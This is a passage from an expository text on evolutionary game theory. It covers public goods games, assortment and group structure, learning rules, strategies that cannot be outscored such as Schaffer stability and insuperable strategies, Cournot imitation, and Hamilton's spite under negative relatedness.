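In the first group, the pot of 18 gives everyone 4.5, so contributors earn 3.5 and the free rider 4.5. In the second, the pot of 6 gives everyone 1.5, so the contributor earns 0.5 and the free riders 1.5. Contributors earn one unit less than free riders in each group, but across both groups the four contributors average 2.75 and the four free riders 2.25, because most contributors are in the group with the larger pot and most free riders are in the other. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

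If payoffs serve as reproductive weights, whether contributors increase depends on where individuals compete. If all eight compete for the same eight places, contributors have 55% of the total weight, so they can expect to increase from their present 50%. If each group keeps its own four places, the same payoffs lower contributors' expected share from 75% to 70% in the first group and from 25% to 10% in the second, which takes their overall share from 50% to 40%.

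The division into three and one is favourable to contributors, and chance would not always produce it. If four contributors and four free riders join two groups at random, three outcomes are possible:

| Contributors in the two groups | Probability | Contributors' average payoff | Free riders' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 2.9% | 5 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 45.7% | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 2 and 2 | 51.4% | 2 | 3 |

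Averaged over the three outcomes, free riders lead by 0.14. This agrees with the threshold for random groups, which is 7 for N = 8 and n = 4, just above the multiplier of 6. With three groups of four, the threshold would be 5.5 and contributors would lead. Contributors do better if they share a group with other contributors more often than they would by chance, which biologists call assortment.

If people copy others, it matters whether they look at individuals or at groups. Suppose that someone in the example chooses a group with a probability proportional to its total payoff, 15 for the first and 5 for the second, and then copies a random member of it. That person ends up contributing with a probability of 62.5%, compared with 55% for someone who copies successful individuals from the whole population and 40% for someone who copies successful individuals in their own group. *When groups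 attract*, a paper of September 2026, reports that theoretical work on these forms of imitation has also found copying purely by group success to be the most favourable to cooperation, and cites some empirical support for the advantage of copying successful groups.

People may learn from a different group than the one they play in. In *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (2025), players for each game come from the whole population and may decline to take part, but they compare their payoffs only with members of their own subpopulation. This harms contributors less than comparison among people who have just played in the same game, because the two people compared often played in different games.

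Contributors do worse than non-contributors in every mixed group, so if the groups stay separate, most mixed groups will eventually lose their contributors. The contributors' advantage across groups therefore lasts only if some process keeps producing groups in which contributors are common. Reshuffling everyone in every generation does this to a limited extent, as the table shows.

In *Evolution in group-structured populations can resolve the tragedy of the commons*, Killingback, Bieri and Flatt (2006) found a mechanism that needs no general reshuffling. Individuals in a population of many groups play the public goods game within their own group. Successful individuals leave more offspring, most of whom stay in the group while a few migrate to another. Only the total population is capped, so groups with high payoffs grow at the expense of others. In their simulations, contributing emerges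 and persists as long as migration is limited.

Variation in group size can help contributing spread, because a multiplier that is too low to favour contributing in an average group can be high enough in the smallest ones. At r = 3, a member of a group of six loses 0.5 by contributing, but a member of a group of two gains 0.5. Two contributors paired together earn 2 each, while members of a group with only free riders earn nothing. When a small group happens to consist of contributors, it grows quickly and sends out migrants before free riders take it over.

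Killingback and colleagues stress that their mechanism does not depend on kin selection, reciprocity, punishment or the option of not taking part. Of these claims, the one about kin selection is doubtful. If most offspring stay where they were born, the members of a group are often relatives, and a contributor's unit goes disproportionately to individuals with the same strategy. This is the assortment described above, and limited migration is biologists' standard explanation for it.

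### Populations whose size depends on payoffs

The Moran process keeps the population size at N, even after free riders have cut everyone's payoff to zero. In EvoLudo's online tutorial *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*, Hauert objects that higher reproductive success usually leads to larger or denser populations, and that the size stays the same only in special cases. Free riders who lower everyone's payoff may also shrink the population they are taking over.

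In the ecological public goods games that Hauert and his co-workers developed from 2006 onwards, population density depends on payoffs. Each game has room for up to n players. Each place is filled by a contributor, filled by a free rider or left empty, with probabilities equal to the shares of contributors, free riders and unused space in the environment, so groups are small when density is low. An individual who finds no partners earns nothing.

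Write z for the share of unused space. Averaged over all group sizes, a free rider's lead over a contributor is

1 + (r − 1)z^(n−1) − (r/n)(1 − z^n)/(1 − z).

The formula sums 1 − r/S, the amount a player gains by withholding a unit in a group of S, over group sizes from 2 to n, weighting each term by the probability of that size. With room for eight players and r = 3, free riders earn 0.63 more than contributors when the environment is full and 0.27 more when it is half full. The two earn the same at a density of about 31%, where a player has a little over two partners on average. At a density of 10%, contributors earn 0.18 more. If r is below 2, free riders earn more at every density, since every game has at least two players.

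This creates a feedback loop. As free riders spread, payoffs and density fall, and groups shrink. Once the average group is smaller than about r, contributors earn more on average than free riders, even though they earn less than the free riders in any mixed group. Contributors then spread, payoffs and density recover, groups grow, and free riders earn more again. According to EvoLudo, the population goes extinct when the multiplier is low, oscillates indefinitely when it is intermediate, and settles into a stable mixture of the two types when it is high.

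The rational choice and the strategy favoured by selection agree in this model at any density. The population is so large that players hardly ever meet their competitors, so the free rider's average lead equals what a contributor would gain on average by switching. Small groups make the two differ only if a player's fellow group members are also its competitors.

According to EvoLudo, free riders would do even better by contributing when groups are small enough, because each unit they contribute then returns more than one unit to them. They do not switch, because selection acts on inherited strategies, and a free rider's offspring are free riders.

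An experiment with bacteria shows that falling density does not always rescue contributors. Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, grew *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in a chemostat, a vessel through which fresh growth medium flows continuously. The cells could feed only if some of them released protease, an enzyme that digests protein outside the cell and so also feeds cells that do not produce it. Populations of producers alone kept a high density, but non-producing cheaters drove the whole population extinct, which Lynn and colleagues call a collapsing tragedy of the commons. One likely reason is that the vessel is mixed, so producers do not end up in small groups of their own when density falls, and the remaining cheaters still share whatever enzyme is left.

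### Learning from one's own payoffs

In all the models above, strategies spread through comparisons between individuals, but people can also compare their own options. Under the simplest such rule, best reply, players take turns choosing whatever gives them the highest payoff given what the others are doing. In the four-player game at r = 6, where contributing is dominant, everybody contributes once each player has had a turn. With the same payoffs, a population of four imitators usually ends up with nobody contributing.

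Suppose instead that players make mistakes. At each step, one player compares its payoff with what the other choice would have earned, and switches with a probability that rises with the gain, according to the same S-shaped function as in the imitation model above. Couto, Giaimo and Hilbe (2022) introduced this rule in *Introspection dynamics*. The gain from contributing is r/N − 1 whatever the others do, so the players learn independently. In the long run, the ratio of time a player spends contributing to time it spends free riding is e^(w(r/N − 1)).

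The table compares this with imitation in the same group of four, with w = 0.5 and very rare mutations in the case of imitation:

| Multiplier | Payoff change from contributing | Time spent contributing, learning from own payoffs | Time spent contributing, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.25 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 18% |
| 6 | +0.5 | 56% | 18% |
| 12 | +2 | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | +4 | 88% | 18% |

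A higher multiplier makes players who learn from their own payoffs contribute more and has no effect on imitators. The learners contribute only 56% of the time at r = 6 because w is small. With a larger w, they would contribute almost all the time as soon as r exceeded 4, while imitators would almost never contribute. The threshold for learners is the group size n, whatever the population size. In the game with ten individuals, groups of five and r = 7, learners would mostly contribute, even though selection in the same population favours free riding.

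These rules assume that players know what payoff the other choice would have given. *Directional learning and the provisioning of public goods* (2015) examines players who know only their own past payoffs. They keep changing their contribution in the same direction if the last change came with a higher payoff, and reverse direction if it came with a lower one. If the return per unit, r/n, is above 1, full contribution is an unusually robust Nash equilibrium, because no group of players can gain by deviating together.

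When the return per unit is below 1, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, but it is fragile. In the laboratory game with a return of 0.4 per unit, one player who contributes alone loses 0.6, but three players who happen to contribute together each gain 0.2. Directional learners see their payoff rise after contributing more and continue, so they can contribute even when it is irrational. Fewer players have to move together as the return rises, which is why, according to the 2015 paper, higher returns ease the free-riding problem even below 1.

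The same confusion can mislead players when contributing is rational. At r = 6 in a group of four, a player who withholds a unit loses 0.5. But if two others start contributing in the same round, the player's payoff rises by 2.5, so withholding seems to have helped. Such errors occur in both directions, so a directional learner follows its own interest only on average.

*Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) concerns repeated games between two players, one of whom copies whichever action earned more in the previous round. In a broad class of symmetric two-player public goods games, this imitator is "essentially unbeatable", meaning that no opponent can build up more than a small lead over it. If each player has one unit to contribute and r = 3, an opponent can get ahead only by free riding while the imitator contributes. This gives the opponent a lead of one unit, and only once, because the imitator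 then free rides too. An imitator who starts by free riding never falls behind. Against such an imitator, a payoff-maximising opponent contributes in every round, because this earns 0.5 per round instead of nothing. The imitator earns 1.5 per round, so it keeps free riding.

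## The same gap in other games: strategies that cannot be outscored

In a single shared group, a free rider never earns less than anyone else, whatever the multiplier. Many other games have a strategy with this property, and in some of them, as in the public goods game when r exceeds N, a player seeking the highest payoff would avoid it. Biologists, economists and mathematicians have described such strategies under different names and with slightly different conditions.

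### A mutant has to beat the residents

Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everybody has it, selection removes any rare mutant. Their definition assumes a population so large that mutants and residents face the same mix of opponents. In a small population their opponents differ, because a lone mutant meets only residents, while each resident may also meet the mutant.

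Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, adjusted the definition for this. In his version, a strategy is stable if no lone mutant earns more than the residents earn on average. Suppose that N individuals play in groups of n. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, writes the condition as

mutant's payoff ≤ [(n − 1) × payoff of the mutant's co-players + (N − n) × payoff of everyone else] / (N − 1).

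The mutant can change the payoffs of its co-players but not those of the rest of the population. If the whole population plays together, everyone else is a co-player. In that case, when r is above N in the public goods game, universal free riding is stable although it is not a Nash equilibrium, and universal contributing is a Nash equilibrium but is not stable. For groups smaller than the population, the condition gives the same threshold for r as the comparison of average payoffs did.

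Schaffer's stable strategy is a best choice when all the others use it too, if each player is trying to maximise their lead over the others' average payoff rather than their own payoff. With two players, this relative payoff game is zero-sum, since one player's lead is the other's deficit. As *Unbeatable Imitation* notes, Schaffer had already observed that his stable strategies are exactly the symmetric Nash equilibria of the relative payoff game, as long as nobody randomises. So a small population can end up at a Nash equilibrium of the relative payoff game rather than of the original game.

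Schaffer calls the resulting behaviour "spiteful" because a player with a stable strategy acts to increase its own payoff and to decrease its competitors' payoffs. The second effect becomes stronger as the population shrinks. Chalub and Souza trace the idea that selection may maximise relative rather than absolute payoff to Hamilton and to a 2004 paper by Mark Stegeman and Paul Rhode, *Stochastic Darwinian Equilibria in Small and Large Populations*.

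The correction for small populations usually fades as N grows, but not always. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, gives a game in which residents earn 2 against each other and 0 against a mutant, while a mutant earns 2 against a resident and −1 against another mutant. The residents' strategy is stable by the definition for infinite populations. In any finite population, though, a lone mutant earns 2, and the residents earn slightly less because each of them meets the mutant. Whatever the population's size, the mutants increase until there are three of them, at which point both types earn the same. The example depends on mutants and residents earning exactly the same against residents. If residents did even slightly better against each other, a large enough population would resist any given number of mutants.

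### Protection against takeover as well as invasion

Schaffer considered a single mutant, but a strategy that does badly while it is rare may do well once it is more common. Nowak and colleagues therefore count a strategy as stable in a finite population only if a lone mutant has lower fitness than the residents and takes over with a probability below 1/N.

Suppose that everyone plays a two-player game with everyone else, with these payoffs to the player on the left:

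| | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | a | b |
| B | c | d |

Strategy B is then stable against A, under weak selection, if

b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2)

and

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

The first inequality is Schaffer's condition. A lone A player meets N − 1 B players and earns b from each, while each B player meets the A player once and N − 2 other B players. The second inequality follows from the weak-selection formula for the fixation probability. At N = 2 both inequalities reduce to b < c.

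The second part is needed because the first can hold without it. In a game from Taylor and colleagues, A earns 2.9 against A and 1.8 against B, while B earns 2.2 against A and 2 against B. A lone A player earns less than the B players in a population of any size. Yet in populations of 10 to 76, A takes over more often than a neutral mutant would, because A players earn well once there are several of them. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* finds the same conflict in snowdrift games, in which individuals choose how much effort to put into a shared benefit. In some of these games, selection works against any slightly different mutant while it is rare but still favours its fixation.

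Even when one strategy dominates another, population size can change which of them is stable. Nowak and colleagues describe a game in which B dominates A. In populations of up to 17, only A is stable. Between 18 and 21 both are, and from 22 upwards only B is.

### Insuperable strategies

Chalub and Souza compare the payoffs of two players rather than modelling a population. They call a strategy insuperable if the player who uses it never receives a lower payoff than the opponent, whatever the opponent does.

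In a symmetric game with two strategies the test is short. Players who choose the same strategy earn the same, so a and d don't matter. If they choose differently, the A player earns b and the B player earns c. If b is greater than c, A is insuperable, and if c is greater than b, B is. Dominance depends on other comparisons, a with c and b with d, so the two tests can point in opposite directions. Chalub and Souza give this example:

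| | Against the first strategy | Against the second strategy |
|---|---|---|
| First strategy | 2 | 5 |
| Second strategy | 4 | 8 |

The second strategy dominates, since it earns 4 instead of 2 against the first strategy and 8 instead of 5 against the second. Two rational players would therefore earn 8 each. If one of them switches to the first strategy, that player's payoff falls to 5 and the other's falls to 4, so the switcher ends up one unit ahead. In a population of two, with one player using each strategy and payoffs as reproductive weights, the first strategy takes over with probability 5/9, although each player would then earn 2 instead of the 8 they would earn if both used the second.

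Taylor and colleagues call any strategy with b > c "spiteful", which is broader than the everyday meaning. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator also earns more than the cooperator, but defection is the player's best choice, so spite isn't needed to explain it. The label is only informative when the strategy that outscores the other player also gives its user a lower payoff than the alternative.

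### Why there is always one

Chalub and Souza prove that in every two-player game with finitely many strategies, at least one player has an insuperable strategy if players may randomise. This holds even when the two players have different options and payoffs.

The proof applies Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities, to a table of the first player's lead over the second for each pair of choices. It follows that either the first player can mix their choices so as to be ahead on average against everything the second player might do, or the second player can mix theirs so as never to be behind on average. In both cases at least one player has an insuperable strategy. If the game is symmetric, both players have one, because each can do whatever the other can.

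Suppose the first player leads by 1 if the two choices match and trails by 10 if they differ. The second player can choose by tossing a coin and will lead by 4.5 on average whatever the first player does, so the first player has no mixture that guarantees a tie.

The concept of a strategy that cannot be outscored ignores how much a player earns in absolute terms, as a game between a monopolist and a potential competitor shows. In Chalub and Souza's version, the monopolist earns 5 and the competitor 1 if the competitor stays out. When the competitor enters, each earns 2 if the monopolist accepts this and 0 if it starts a price war. A competitor that wants the highest payoff and believes the threat of a war stays out, to earn 1 rather than 0. A competitor that cares only about not earning less than the monopolist enters despite the threat, because staying out leaves it 4 behind and entering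 always results in a tie.

In symmetric two-player games, an insuperable strategy satisfies the same inequality that Schaffer had used for a population of two, though Chalub and Souza do not draw this connection. Their theorem also covers games in which the players have different roles, and it shows that an insuperable strategy exists if players may randomise; otherwise there may be none. According to *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010), a finite symmetric two-player game has a pure strategy that is stable in Schaffer's sense unless its relative payoff game is of the rock-paper-scissors type, where every strategy loses to some other. *Unbeatable strategies* (2024) develops a general framework for such concepts, in which players have preferences over relative outcomes.

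A game can be of the rock-paper-scissors type in relative payoffs even if it has a dominant strategy:

| | Against the first | Against the second | Against the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The third strategy is the best reply to every strategy, and two players who use it earn 5 each. But the first strategy outscores the third by 4 to 3, the second outscores the first by 2 to 1, and the third outscores the second by 2 to 1. Only a player who picks each strategy with probability one third is sure not to be outscored on average.

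The imitator from the repeated games also loses in this game. An opponent who plays the first strategy against the third, then the second against the first, then the third against the second, wins every round by one unit. *Unbeatable Imitation* proves that an opponent can exploit the imitator without limit exactly when the relative payoffs contain such a cycle. Two strategies cannot form a cycle, so the imitator was safe in the public goods game where each player had one unit to contribute.

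The mixed strategy does little to answer the evolutionary question, because its player ties on average with users of each of the three pure strategies. In a population of two, selection therefore neither favours nor opposes it. Most results on the fixation of insuperable strategies cover only two strategies. For more than two, Chalub and Souza rely on a simulation of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other may reject the proposal.

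### How small is small?

If an insuperable strategy is also dominated, selection should favour it in small populations and the dominant strategy in large ones. Chalub and Souza give bounds for where the change happens. They assume that everyone plays everyone else and that average payoffs serve as weights in a Moran process. Let A be the insuperable strategy and B the dominant one, and let j be the number of A players. The total payoff of an A player minus that of a B player is

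(d − a) − (N − j)(d − b) − j(c − a).

The first term is a fixed advantage for A players, which arises because nobody plays against themselves. Each B player misses an encounter worth d, while each A player misses one worth only a. The other two terms are the disadvantage of playing a dominated strategy, and they grow with the population. If N is below the smaller of (d − a)/(d − b) and (d − a)/(c − a), A players earn more than B players at every stage and take over more often than neutral mutants. If N is above the larger of the two, A players earn less at every stage and take over less often than neutral mutants.

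In the first example, with payoffs of 2, 5, 4 and 8, the fixed advantage is 6 and the costs are 3 and 2 per individual, so the bounds are 2 and 3. The theorem doesn't cover populations of two or three, but the fixation formula does. In a population of two, the dominated but insuperable strategy takes over with probability 5/9, above the neutral 1/2. In a population of three, a single player with that strategy earns 5 on average while the other two earn 6, and it takes over with probability 0.28, below the neutral 0.33. Selection therefore favours the insuperable strategy only in a population of two.

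Other payoffs make the window much wider. Taylor and colleagues study a game in which the dominant strategy earns 3.1 against itself and 1.02 against its rival, while the rival earns 3 against the dominant strategy and 1 against itself. Following the dominated strategy lowers the payoff by only 0.1 or 0.02 per encounter, and the fixed advantage is 2.1, so the bounds are 21 and 105. Taylor and colleagues' calculations agree with these bounds and show what happens between them. Up to a population of 30, the dominated strategy takes over more often than a neutral mutant and the dominant one less often. From 31 to 50, a single mutant of either strategy takes over less often than a neutral one, and above 50 selection favours the dominant strategy.

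Whether a population counts as small therefore depends on the game, and a population may be neither clearly small nor clearly large. In *More can be better*, Pires and Broom (2022) computed how a single mutant's fixation probability changes with population size for all 24 possible orderings of four distinct positive payoffs. A neutral mutant's fixation probability always falls as the population grows. But in twelve of the orderings, they found payoffs for which a mutant's fixation probability rises over some range of sizes, sometimes after falling. They suspect that earlier work missed this because it assumed weak selection.

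### Hawks and doves

In the hawk-dove game, two individuals compete for something worth G. A hawk fights for it and a dove gives way to a hawk. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning, and the loser pays a cost C, so they earn (G − C)/2 on average. Two doves earn G/2 on average. Chalub and Souza use G = 3 and C = 10:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3.5 | 3 |
| Dove | 0 | 1.5 |

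Neither strategy is dominant, because it is better to play dove against a hawk and hawk against a dove. In a very large population, hawks and doves earn the same when the share of hawks is G/C, here 30%. But hawk is insuperable however costly fighting is, because two hawks score the same and a hawk never scores less than a dove it meets.

In one version of the game in Schaffer's paper, each individual plays hawk with some probability, and his condition gives a stable probability of (G/C) × N/(N − 2). With these payoffs that is 37.5% in a population of ten, 60% in a population of four and 90% in a population of three. In a population of two, both should always fight, and each loses 3.5 on average. Neill notes that in this game the difference from an infinite population disappears as N grows.

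Chalub and Souza instead let each individual be either a hawk or a dove for life, in a Moran process with weights of 1 + payoff/N. They report that a lone hawk takes over more often than a neutral mutant in small populations, and that this advantage ends at about N = 13. The cut-off depends on how it is calculated. With these weights, the fixation formula gives a lone hawk a probability just below the neutral value of 1/N in a population of nine, whereas the weak-selection condition of Nowak and colleagues favours hawks up to N = 19. Near the cut-off, the fixation probability differs very little from 1/N.

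The formula also gives the chances of a lone dove among hawks, which matter as much:

| Population | Neutral mutant | Lone hawk takes over | Lone dove takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| 4 | 25% | 29.6% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 22.3% | 27.9% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 12.7% | 21.7% |
| 13 | 7.7% | 7.3% | 15.1% |

In populations of five or more, a dove replaces hawks more easily than a hawk replaces doves, because a lone dove among hawks avoids the fights in which the hawks damage each other. Chalub and Souza write, "In a small population, violence will be selected." This is right for populations of two or three. For populations of five to eight, it is true only in the sense that a lone hawk is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, and a lone dove is more likely still.

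Chalub and Souza note that real small populations also differ from the model in that their members are often close relatives, and that relatedness is associated with less aggression within a species. The definition of an insuperable strategy ignores relatedness, unlike Hamilton's earlier notion of an unbeatable strategy. Chalub and Souza think relatedness may offset the advantage of hawks, and they describe the evidence on aggression and population size as scarce.

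### The public goods game as a set of pairwise games

The tests so far apply to two players, while a public goods game may have many. Chalub and Souza connect them by replacing one game among N players with N − 1 games in pairs. A player meets each of the others once and receives the average of the results. For four players and r = 6, the payoffs in pairs are these:

| | Against a contributor | Against a free rider |
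|---|---|---|
| Contributor | 5 | 0.5 |
| Free rider | 4.5 | 0 |

The pairwise table reproduces the group game's payoffs when averaged over a player's pairings with the other members. A contributor receives r − 1 against another contributor and r/N − 1 against a free rider, while a free rider receives (N − 1)r/N against a contributor and 0 against another free rider. With r = 6 and N = 4, a contributor who plays with two contributors and one free rider receives (5 + 5 + 0.5)/3 = 3.5, as in the group game. The table differs from the two-person public goods game, in which a multiplier of 6 would give a lone contributor 2 and the free rider 3.

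Contributing dominates free riding, since 5 exceeds 4.5 and 0.5 exceeds 0, but free riding is insuperable, since 4.5 exceeds 0.5. Free riding also passes both parts of the test by Nowak and colleagues, since 1.5 is less than 4.5 and 13.5 is less than 22.5.

The bounds on population size follow too. If groups of n form at random in a population of N, the table is the same with n in place of N. The fixed advantage of free riders is r − 1, and free riding lowers a player's own payoff by r/n − 1 per encounter, whoever the opponent is. The two bounds therefore coincide at n(r − 1)/(r − n). For groups of five and r = 6 this is 25, the population size found earlier at which contributors and free riders earn equal payoffs.

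Chalub and Souza call the public goods game "maximally sharp" in this respect, but they place the change at N = r, where only the rational choice changes. In their game the group grows with the population, so the bound becomes N(r − 1)/(r − N), which is always larger than N.

The reduction works only if each additional contributor changes payoffs by the same amount. The games of Hauert and McAvoy, in which the multiplier depends on the number of contributors, do not generally reduce to pairs. Even when a reduction exists, it can be misleading, and Chalub and Souza illustrate this with a game from their childhood in Rio de Janeiro. In *zerinho-ou-um*, three children each show one finger or none. If exactly two match, they win and the third loses. If all three match, they play again. Neither choice is insuperable, because a child loses if the other two both make the opposite choice.

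The original payoffs do not reduce to pairs, so Chalub and Souza change what the children receive when all three match, which does not affect who beats whom. The game then reduces to a two-player game in which both players earn a point if they match and nothing if they don't. The players always tie in that game, so every strategy is insuperable, although none is in the original. The reduction leaves out the possibility of two children being on the same side against a third. Chalub and Souza add that changing payoffs in this way may also invalidate conclusions about fixation.

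### Firms that copy the most profitable firm

Economists have found the same gap in competition between firms. In Cournot competition, named after the nineteenth-century French economist who proposed the model, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose there are two firms, and the price minus the cost of a unit is 12 minus their total output. If each produces 4, the margin is 4 and each earns 16. This is the Nash equilibrium. The following table shows what happens if one firm changes its output while the other stays at 4:

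| Output | Own profit | Rival's profit | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| 6 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A firm that produces 6 gives up 4 units of profit and reduces its rival's profit by 8. Both firms sell at the same margin, so the one that sells more earns more as long as the margin is positive. Producing 6 is also insuperable, because the firm's lead over a rival that produces y is (6 − y)², which is never negative. If the rival produces 8, for instance, both lose money, but the firm loses 12 and the rival 16.

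When both firms produce 6, the margin is zero, so neither makes any profit. This is the competitive output, which economists expect if no firm can influence the price.

Imitation can take firms there. Suppose both produce 4 and one produces 5 by mistake. It earns 15 and the other 12, so the other copies it and both earn 10. If one then tries 6, it earns 6 and the other 5, and the other copies it again. The process stops there, because a firm that tries 5 earns 5 while its rival earns 6, and a firm that tries 7 loses 7 while its rival loses 6. *Unbeatable Imitation* reports a general result that the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997. If identical firms copy the most successful one and occasionally make small mistakes, their output converges in the long run to the competitive level. Later authors extended this to a wider class of games in which payoffs depend on a player's own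 action and a total.

A firm that learns from its own profits can earn less than an imitator. If the imitator produces 6, the other firm maximises its profit by producing 3. The margin is then 3, so the imitator earns 18 and the profit-maximiser 9. Neither firm changes its output, because the imitator is already earning more and its rival is already making its best reply. *Unbeatable Imitation* cites a 2009 paper by Schipper, which shows that imitators earn strictly more in the long run than firms that always choose the best reply to the last round. The idea for *Unbeatable Imitation* came from an experiment in which people played a Cournot game against computers with different learning rules. On average, people easily beat every program except the one that copied the more successful player.

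As in the public goods game, the result depends on whether a firm's competitors for survival are also its competitors in the market. Ireland considers N firms divided into separate markets of n firms each, and supposes that each firm compares itself with all the others. With two firms per market and the numbers above, the stable output is 6 with one market, 4.5 with two and about 4.15 with five. It approaches 4, the Nash equilibrium, as the number of markets grows. This change depends on the factor (N − n)/(N − 1), which also multiplies the return on a contribution when groups form at random.

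Contests for a prize follow the same pattern. Suppose two people spend money to win a prize worth 12, and each one's chance of winning is their share of the total spending. At the Nash equilibrium, each spends 3 and expects to gain 3. If one spends 6 instead, that person expects to gain 2 and the other 1. No one can outscore a player who spends 6, but two people who both do so together spend the prize's full value. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* adds a costly decision whether to take part, and finds that players enter more often and make more effort under Schaffer's kind of stability than at the Nash equilibrium. Their total spending can then exceed the prize.

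The claim about firms bears on Milton Friedman's argument for assuming that firms maximise profits. He suggested that the assumption summarises the conditions for survival well, since firms that fail to maximise profits go under. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, answered that this isn't generally true if firms have market power. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but it is still more likely to survive than its rivals if it harms them more.

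By this argument, a firm is successful even when it loses money, provided that others lose more. Ireland doubts that anyone would copy such a firm. In one of his examples, a firm with a new strategy loses 1, its direct rival loses 10, and two firms in another market earn 2 each. The other three firms average −2, so by Schaffer's condition the new strategy can spread, though the firms earning 2 would have to copy a bankrupt firm. Ireland therefore also requires a mutant to at least break even.

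In the Cournot example, this matters once firms have fixed costs. If each must pay 10 whatever it produces, two firms at the competitive output of 6 would both lose 10. With Ireland's requirement, they settle at 5 each, where a margin of 2 per unit just covers the fixed cost. A firm that moved up to 6 would lose 4 and its rival 5, so it would still be ahead, but neither would survive to be imitated.

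## Hamilton's spite and negative relatedness

A free rider in a group of four with a multiplier of 6 lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and that of each other member by 1.5. Chalub and Souza name this behaviour after Hamilton, who asked in 1970 whether natural selection could produce such behaviour. He concluded that it could if the victims are less similar to the actor than the average member of the population. In a small population, everyone except the actor meets this condition.

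### Hamilton's question

Animals often attack others of their own species, drive them off territories or even kill and eat them. Hamilton (1970), in *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model*, described such incidents as selfishness. The victor gains at the victim's expense, and the gain is enough to explain why the behaviour evolved. He then asked whether the harm could be an advantage in itself, and whether an animal would ever be "ready to harm itself in order to harm another more", which he called spite.

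Biologists classify social behaviour by its effects on the actor, who does something, and the recipient, who experiences the consequences:

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Actor gains | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| Actor loses | Altruism | Spite |

Behaviour in the top row needs no special explanation. For altruism, Hamilton had provided one in 1964. According to what biologists now call Hamilton's rule, selection favours a behaviour if

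RB > C.

C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient, and R is their relatedness. (R is different from the multiplier r.) Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so an animal that gives up one offspring to help a sibling raise three more satisfies the rule, since 1.5 is greater than 1.

The same inequality applies to spite. B is negative when an act harms the recipient, so RB is positive only if R is negative too. With R = −0.2 and B = −8, for example, RB is 1.6, and selection favours the harmful act if it lowers the actor's own fitness by less than 1.6.

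In 1964 Hamilton thought that selection could not favour spite. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001), in *Spite*, report that he changed his mind after discussions with George Price. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, quotes Hamilton's own account, which adds that Price had reached the same conclusion independently.

The meaning of relatedness had changed. In the 1964 theory it came from the probability that two individuals carry copies of the same ancestral gene, and a probability cannot be negative. Price's approach started from an equation in which the change in a trait's average depends on the covariance between the trait and fitness, or how far the two rise and fall together. Frank explains that relatedness then depends only on the statistical association between the genes of actor and recipient, whatever its cause, and this association can be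 negative.

### Similarity measured against the population

Taylor, Irwin and Day (2000), in *Inclusive Fitness in Finite Deme-structured and Stepping-stone Populations*, give a short derivation of the rule. Suppose a fraction q of the population carries a gene for some social behaviour. Each carrier gives up C offspring and changes the offspring of one other individual by B. Let s be the probability that this other individual is also a carrier. Each act then changes the number of carriers in the next generation by sB − C and the number of non-carriers by (1 − s)B. If the effects are small, the carriers' share of the population changes by

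q(1 − q)(RB − C), where R = (s − q)/(1 − q).

The carriers' share therefore rises exactly when RB is greater than C. If recipients are always carriers, R is 1. If they are carriers as often as the population as a whole, R is zero, because the benefits go to carriers and non-carriers in proportion to their numbers and only the cost changes their shares. If they are carriers less often than that, R is negative.

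In a small population, relatedness (R) is negative even if the actor picks recipients at random, because a carrier cannot be its own recipient. Suppose that four of ten individuals are carriers. Each carrier chooses among nine others, of whom three are carriers. That is 33.3%, compared with 40% in the whole population, so R is (0.333 − 0.4)/0.6, or −1/9. If seven of the ten are carriers, the figures are 66.7% and 70%, and R is again −1/9.

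The general formula follows from a requirement about averages. An individual drawn at random from the whole population, the actor included, is a carrier with probability q, so the actor's relatedness to that individual must be zero. The draw produces the actor itself once in N times, with a relatedness of 1, and one of the others the rest of the time. Therefore

(1/N) × 1 + [(N − 1)/N] × R = 0,

which gives R = −1/(N − 1). This is −1 in a population of two, −1/3 in a population of four and −1/99 in a population of 100.

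Taylor, Irwin and Day point out that the older definition of relatedness, the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent, fails in a finite population. An individual drawn at random from a population of N is the actor itself with probability 1/N, so the probability of sharing a gene by descent is always above zero. But the relatedness that determines selection has to be exactly zero for such a draw. They therefore measure kinship relative to the population average. If G is the probability that the actor and recipient share a gene by descent, and G* is the same probability for two random draws from the population, relatedness is (G − G*)/(1 − G*). Distant kin, for whom G is less than G*, are then negatively related to the actor, even though they share some ancestors.

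### Paying 1 to take 8

Suppose that two individuals who leave each other alone earn 10 each. Either can pay 1 to reduce the other's payoff by 8:

| | Against a harmer | Against a non-harmer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 | 9 |
| Leave alone | 2 | 10 |

Harming is a dominated strategy because it lowers the actor's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does. With relatedness at −1/(N − 1), RB is 8/(N − 1). By Hamilton's rule, selection favours harming when RB is greater than 1, which requires a population of fewer than nine.

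Average payoffs confirm this. If everyone plays everyone else, the harmers' average lead is the same however many of them there are:

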